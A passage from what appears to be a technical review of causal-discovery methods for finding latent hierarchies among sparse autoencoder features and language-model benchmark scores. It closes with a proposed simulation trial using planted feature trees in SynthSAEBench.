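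*Beyond the Black Box*, by Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), is the closest attempt at causal discovery over several levels. They trained SAEs on activations from three stages of image generators that start from noise and gradually remove it, then linked the features across stages with the PC algorithm. Features from the noisiest stage should represent broad concepts, and those from the last stage should represent details.

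An experiment supports this ordering. Switching off the most active feature at the noisiest stage changed the image by 0.220 on a standard measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.020 at the middle stage and 0.002 at the last. But the researchers chose the three levels in advance rather than discovering them through the search. The arrows in their causal model also run from details to broad concepts, the reverse of the latent hierarchies above. They prove their own identifiability theorem because most earlier ones do not apply.

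Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, learned a graph over SAE features in the language model GPT-2 Medium and tested it with interventions. Interventions that followed the graph averaged 5.7 on their score for downstream effects, compared with 1.0 for random ones. This shows that the graph helps to find influential features, but it does not show that the graph's individual arrows are right.

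Two other papers apply causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables and their causal relations together. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models relations both within and across tokens, which addresses the dependence between tokens that rank tests ignore. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) includes a case study with only three latent variables, which are the background, condition and ending of a story.

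### Latent capabilities behind benchmark scores

Researchers have also looked for latent variables behind the test scores of language models, where each model is one observation. Such datasets have far fewer variables than a dictionary, but also far fewer observations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Burnell and colleagues that fitted three latent factors to the scores of 29 models. The fit was below the usual standard in social science, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. With 29 observations, a rank test on two pairs of variables reaches 80% power only when the second canonical correlation is above about 0.5.

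In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analyzed public leaderboard scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Three principal components explain about 97% of the variance in the scores, so they treated the score table as approximately rank 3 without a formal test.

They then used non-Gaussian noise to separate the latent sources within groups of models that share a base model, and looked for one causal graph that fits all the groups. They found a chain from general ability through instruction following to mathematics. Their measure of misfit, which is zero when the sources are independent, was 0.04 for four base models. They left out a fifth that fitted less well. The algorithm also tries every ordering of the three sources in each group, 1,296 combinations for four groups, and keeps the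 one with the least misfit. The 0.04 therefore somewhat understates the misfit.

An intervention partly supported the recovered graph. Fine-tuning on an instruction-following benchmark raised mathematics scores by five percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3-8B improved by 38 points on instruction following but not in mathematics. The recovered effect of instruction following on mathematics is weaker for the Llama models, though not zero. Reporting the misfit and then testing the graph on new models is a good example for work on activations, but the result gives little evidence about whether a search could handle thousands of features.

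### A use for small sets of features

Rank tests are more promising for a few dozen features that a researcher has already chosen. Thirty features have 435 pairs, and each test of a pair against the other 28 features has 27 degrees of freedom. If the smallest second correlation is 0.05, the expected number of false pairs falls below 0.05 with about 27,000 independent Gaussian observations, compared with 293,000 observations for the full dictionary. The researcher can also inspect every cluster and compare a few candidate hierarchies on held-out texts.

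Choosing features is safer than choosing tokens. If a researcher suspects a latent concept of dogs and keeps only tokens about dogs, the concept no longer varies. In the on-off model, the covariances between the concept's features then fall to zero, and the cluster disappears.

Researchers should treat the resulting hierarchy as a hypothesis to test with experiments. Suppose the rank tests place six features from one layer under the same latent variable. A researcher can find a direction at an earlier layer that predicts the sum of the six features, add it to the activations there, and record the features at the later layer. If the six features share a cause that this direction represents, they should change roughly in proportion to their estimated coefficients, and other features should change less. Adding a direction at the same layer would be a poor test, because the SAE calculates all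 six features directly from that layer's activation vector, so they would change whether or not they share a cause.

*H-Probes* (2026) finds directions for depth and distance in trees that language models reason about. It notes that the effect of even a successful intervention may come from correlated parts of the representation instead of a unique causal variable. Useful controls are random directions of the same length, and directions built from equally correlated features that the rank tests did not group together.

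Even this limited use is open to reasonable objections. The SAE may not recover the same features twice, and simply clustering the correlations might suggest the same experiments with fewer assumptions. An H-SAE or Tree SAE learns its hierarchy along with the features, so it can adjust both, whereas a rank search treats the features as fixed. At present, these objections rule out using rank tests on a full dictionary. The tests are still reasonable for a small set of features, because an unnecessary experiment takes little effort and they may suggest a latent concept that has no feature of its own.

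### A trial with a planted hierarchy

A simulation could show whether the method deserves wider use. SynthSAEBench is a good starting point because it generates activations from known features. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees. Even in this simplified setting, the best SAE reached an average F1 score of only about 0.88 for detecting when the true features fire, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct answers.

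Each tree has a root, two further levels of internal nodes and 64 leaves, so 64 trees provide 4,096 leaves. The trial would treat the leaves as measured features and remove the internal nodes' own directions from the activations, so that those nodes are latent. Initially, each root could fire on 10% of tokens, and every other node could fire on a quarter of the tokens where its parent fires, independently of its siblings.

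The next table gives the approximate number of independent observations that a test on two pairs needs at each level for 80% power at 5% significance. The last column assumes a Wald test that allows for on-off firing.

| Decision | Second canonical correlation | Gaussian features | On-off features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two leaves share a parent? | 0.20 | 190 | 18,000 |
| Do two parents of leaves share a parent? | 0.048 | 3,500 | 85,000 |
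| Do two children of roots share a root? | 0.014 | 40,000 | 220,000 |

Sparsity increases the required sample most at the bottom, by a factor of more than 90. In all three rows, two related leaves fire together only about five to eight times in the on-off sample. The figures are therefore rough, but they suggest that the number of joint firings matters more than the number of tokens.

The trial could then proceed as follows.

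1. Generate firings from the planted trees, and a control set with the same firing rates but no hierarchy. Any latent variable found in the control set is false.
2. Run the search on the true firings for one tree, eight trees and all 64, with sample sizes from 10,000 to 10 million. Use both an exact rank test and an equivalence test.
3. Add realistic complications one at a time. SynthSAEBench draws each sample independently, so the trial would need to make concepts persist from token to token, until the previous 500 tokens explain about as much variance as Lubana and colleagues found. Siblings could then exclude each other.
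4. Add the benchmark's random correlations between features, starting near zero. They come from 25 shared factors, so they break the exact rank of the planted clusters and show how much misfit each test tolerates.
5. Convert the firings to activations, train several SAEs from different random starting points, and repeat the search on the learned features. To match these to the true ones, use the method in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which pairs each learned feature with the true feature it correlates with most.
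6. For each level, report the share of true clusters recovered and the number of false ones. Repeat the upper levels starting from the correct lower clusters, to separate fresh errors from inherited ones.
7. Run an H-SAE, a Tree SAE and an ordinary clustering of correlations on the same data.

SynthSAEBench can generate hundreds of thousands of samples a second on one graphics processor, so 10 million take about a minute at most. The search and the SAE training would take most of the computing time.

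If the search fails on the true firings of a single tree, there is no reason to try it on real activations. If it works on true firings but not on learned features, the problem is the SAE, and a better rank test will not help. If it recovers only the lowest level, that would justify using the method to group features but not to infer a hierarchy. A trial on a real network makes sense only if the search also recovers the second level from learned features, finds few latent variables in the control set and does better than ordinary clustering.
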